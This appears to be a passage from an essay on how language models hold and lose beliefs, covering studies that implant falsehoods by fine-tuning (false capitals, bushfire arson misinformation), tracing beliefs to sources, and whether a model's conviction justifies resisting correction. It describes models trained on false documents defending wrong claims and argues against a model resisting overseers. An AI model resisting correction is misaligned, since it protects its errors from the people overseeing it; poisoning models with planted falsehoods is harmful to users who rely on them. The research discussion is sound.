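Implanted falsehoods spread much less in a later study. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. The researchers then tested the models in a game with eight city cards. A fixed program asked a model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities, and picked the card that best fitted the answers. The false training raised the rate at which the program picked the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with training on true statements.

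Part of this gap comes from the game, because the program can correct for one wrong answer. But even on a single question that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the answer that fitted the false capital only 42 per cent of the time. The kind of training probably matters too. Slocum and colleagues found that varied documents were a major reason their implants spread, whereas Tian and Rizoiu used statements built from templates. The claim that Berlin is the capital of France also contradicts an enormous amount of text, and blatant falsehoods were the hardest to implant in the earlier study.

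Tian and Rizoiu also tried to undo the damage by training the model further on true statements. This restored the right answers but not the decisions that depended on them, so a developer who tested the correction only by asking factual questions, such as the capital of France, would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

They found something similar with real misinformation about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Facebook posts had claimed that police in New South Wales arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, 183 people faced legal action, and police charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After a model was trained on the false posts, 15 of its 36 answers about the fires stated that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Some models repeated the story without the number. When the researchers corrected the figure in the posts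 to 24 but kept the misleading wording, models still learned to claim that there had been arson arrests.

### Withdrawing a belief whose source is lost

If the newspaper that printed the architect's obituary admits that a trainee invented many of its dates that year, the admission is a defeater for anyone who remembers reading the birthday there. But it won't affect a reader who remembers only the date. Similarly, Sally couldn't have reconsidered her belief about broccoli on learning that some magazine was disreputable unless she remembered reading the claim in that magazine.

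A language model is usually like the forgetful reader, because its parameters don't label the birthday with the newspaper's name. If the model has also learned that this newspaper published the obituary, it could work out that the date is suspect. Otherwise it can accept that the newspaper's dates were unreliable and still give 4 May.

This is an awkward case for Goldman's 1979 theory. Jones's beliefs about his childhood were unjustified because he could have thought about what his parents told him and given those beliefs up. But the model may have no available process that would use the newspaper's admission to revise its belief about the birthday. If a reliable process originally produced that belief, the belief seems to remain justified even after everyone has found out that its only source was bad. A reliabilist could avoid this by defining the process more narrowly, as recalling dates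 that this newspaper printed that year, but that brings back the generality problem. Goldman didn't discuss such a case, so this too is an inference.

Developers may be able to restore the missing connection between a belief and its source from outside the model. Fierro and colleagues list several things that might justify a model's beliefs, including citations to sources, written reasoning, and methods for attributing an answer to particular training documents. A common approach to attribution estimates how much less probable an answer would have been if the model had not been trained on a given document. If the method identifies the obituary, the developers have a reason to doubt the birthday once the newspaper makes its admission.

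Copies make this harder. If 200 websites reproduced the obituary, removing one copy would change the answer very little, because the model would still learn the same date from the other 199. A method that examines documents one at a time could therefore rate every copy as unimportant. Developers would have to recognize the copies as one source and estimate the effect of removing them together.

Even successful tracing doesn't show whether the text that taught the model a belief was true. It also gives the reason for the belief to the developers, not to the model. Hila made the same point about methods for explaining a model's inner workings. Once developers have found the source, they still have to remove the belief and whatever the model built on it, and the experiment with false capitals suggests that this is harder than changing the answer. Withdrawing a source is much simpler for a system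 that looks facts up, since its operator can remove the page from the search results.

### When a belief should count against correction

People who correct a model can be wrong. If a developer trains a model to replace a true birthday with a false one, the model loses weak knowledge. Its score on that question falls from 1 to 0 on Goldman's scale, and so may the score of anyone who asks the model. This is an argument for giving a model's existing beliefs some weight, and it requires only that the beliefs be true, even if the model has no reasons for them.

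But the people deciding whether to make the correction can't use that truth as a premise, just as the user who asked about the last train to Graz couldn't. They can see how firmly the model holds its belief, but the model trained on false documents also defended 450 °F firmly. If neither a model nor the people overseeing it can tell its true beliefs from its false ones, its conviction is no reason to resist correction. None of the researchers discussed here draws this conclusion; it is an inference from their results.

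One of Lee's experiments shows how much depends on telling right answers from wrong ones. He adjusted Qwen3-4B's internal activity to try to make it keep the answers that a classifier judged correct. Although the classifier was considerably better than chance, this raised accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. When he used the correct answers instead of the classifier's guesses, accuracy rose by 6.9 points.

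A track record, unlike conviction, can give a belief weight. Suppose a model and a human checker each answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. The figures below are invented.

| Model's accuracy | Checker's accuracy | Only the model is right | Only the checker is right | Checker is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 95% | 4.25% | 14.25% | 77% |
| 99% | 95% | 4.95% | 0.95% | 16% |

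If the less accurate model accepted every correction, it would give up a true belief on 4.25 per cent of the questions but fix a false one on 14.25 per cent. Under the same policy, the more accurate model would give up about five true beliefs for every false one it fixed. The two models might be equally confident, but they differ in reliability, which the overseers can measure without asking either model for its reasons.

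Like the records that users rely on, this record has to cover similar questions and the current version of the model. Someone other than the model has to keep it, because a model's belief that it is usually right may be as mistaken as any of its other beliefs.

Even a very good record gives the overseers only a reason to check a correction before they make it, for instance by consulting the birth register. It doesn't mean the model should try to stop them. If they have overestimated its reliability, they will need to be able to change its beliefs, and a model that resisted whenever it was confident would also protect its mistakes. This step is again an inference.

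An internalist can fairly object that a model's record isn't the only thing that should count. When the models in the puzzle experiment refused to accept a wrong answer, they often quoted the clue that contradicted it. The user could read that clue and see that the model was right without knowing anything about its past performance. Reasons like this should count even when the model has no record, as long as somebody can check them. People can usually check a proof or a calculation by working through it, but they would have to bake a cake to check a fluent explanation of why cakes need 450 °F.
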